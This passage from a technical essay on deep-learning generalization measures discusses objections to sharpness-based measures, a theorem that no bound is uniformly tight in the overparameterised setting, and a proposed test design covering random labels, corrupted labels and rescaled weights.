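A second objection is that newer measures have already solved these problems by normalising sharpness, using the whole distribution of margins, or measuring distance from the starting weights. They reply that they tested variants of this kind and still found trends that reversed. The objection still has some merit, because scaling the noise to each weight removed most of the surrogate's variation, and the table has no equivalent of Tsuzuku and colleagues' normalised sharpness.

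The last objection is that the marginal-likelihood bound, which they use as their reference, may be stable because of the omissions described in the sixth section. They answer that if the bound stopped tracking test error in some setting where a measure of the trained network still worked, they would count that as evidence for the latter.

### No bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in the overparameterised setting, no bound computed from the training set and the learned function is uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every training method and every source of data. A uniformly tight bound would avoid the failures described above.

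Suppose a task has two classes and 1,000 equally likely inputs, and a network fits 100 of them that are labelled. In one case, the network is also right on the other 900, so its error is zero. In another, coin flips chose the other 900 labels, so the network gets about 450 wrong, an error of about 45 percent. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these two returns the same number. To be a valid upper bound on the error in the second case, that number must be at least 45 percent, which is 45 points too high in the first.

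Letting the bound also depend on the training algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues find that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of data well, no bound for it can be uniformly tight. An algorithm that always answers "cat" learns nothing, but its training error is a good estimate of its test error.

The theorem still allows bounds that are tight for particular combinations of algorithm and data. In the example, knowing that similar inputs usually share a label could rule out the second world. This agrees with Sterkenburg and colleagues that the explanation must include some assumption about real datasets. The theorem concerns the size of the error estimate, so a measure may still correctly rank the networks people actually train. It doesn't affect test sets either, because they supply labels that the formula in the example doesn't use.

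### A combined test

Since no measure can work on every source of data, a test needs a stated scope. The following design uses one dataset, one family of architectures and six training recipes (two optimizers, each with three learning rates). Every recipe runs with five seeds, and every network trains to the same loss.

| Part | Networks | What a sound measure does | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
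| Random labels | True against fully random labels | Is higher for random labels under every recipe | Ignoring the labels, as parameter count does |
| Gaussian inputs | Noise images with random labels | Takes about the same value as for photographs with random labels | Responding to the images, as early training speed does |
| Graded corruption | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent | Rises at each step under every recipe | Separating only the extremes, or reversing with the learning rate, as the path norm did |
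| Clean sweep | Three widths and three depths with true labels | Orders networks that differ in one setting | Responding only to damaged labels, or rising with depth while the gap shrinks |
| Equal-error pairs | Clean networks from the parts above | Varies little | Following the recipe instead of the error |
| Rescaled weights | Copies with the same function | Stays the same | Depending on the scale of the weights |

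The design needs 480 networks, fewer than the 540 that Loftus trained for the clean sweep alone. Each of the eight data conditions (clean, five corruption levels, random labels and noise images) takes 30 networks, as does each of the eight further combinations of width and depth. The last two parts need no new training. The rescaling check should come first because it can reject a measure with a single network.

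For the corrupted parts, the experimenter draws new labels uniformly from all the classes and reports test error on both clean and freshly corrupted labels. For the clean sweep, the experimenter should compute Kendall's tau over models that differ in one hyperparameter at a time, as Jiang and colleagues proposed, and report the result for the worst environment alongside the average, as Dziugaite and colleagues recommend. Pairs of models whose test errors differ by less than the measurement noise must be excluded, which may leave few pairs when the models differ in width.

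The experimenter also compares how much the measure rises from clean labels to 50 percent corruption with how much it varies among networks with equal error. If the rise is smaller, someone can use the measure to detect label noise only if they already know the training recipe. Checking for drift after the networks have fitted their data, as in the third section, would need longer runs.

By Andriushchenko and colleagues' reasoning, changing the labels, images, width or depth changes the loss surface. The fairest evidence for judging a sharpness measure in this design therefore comes from networks trained on clean data that have the same width and depth and differ only in optimizer and learning rate.
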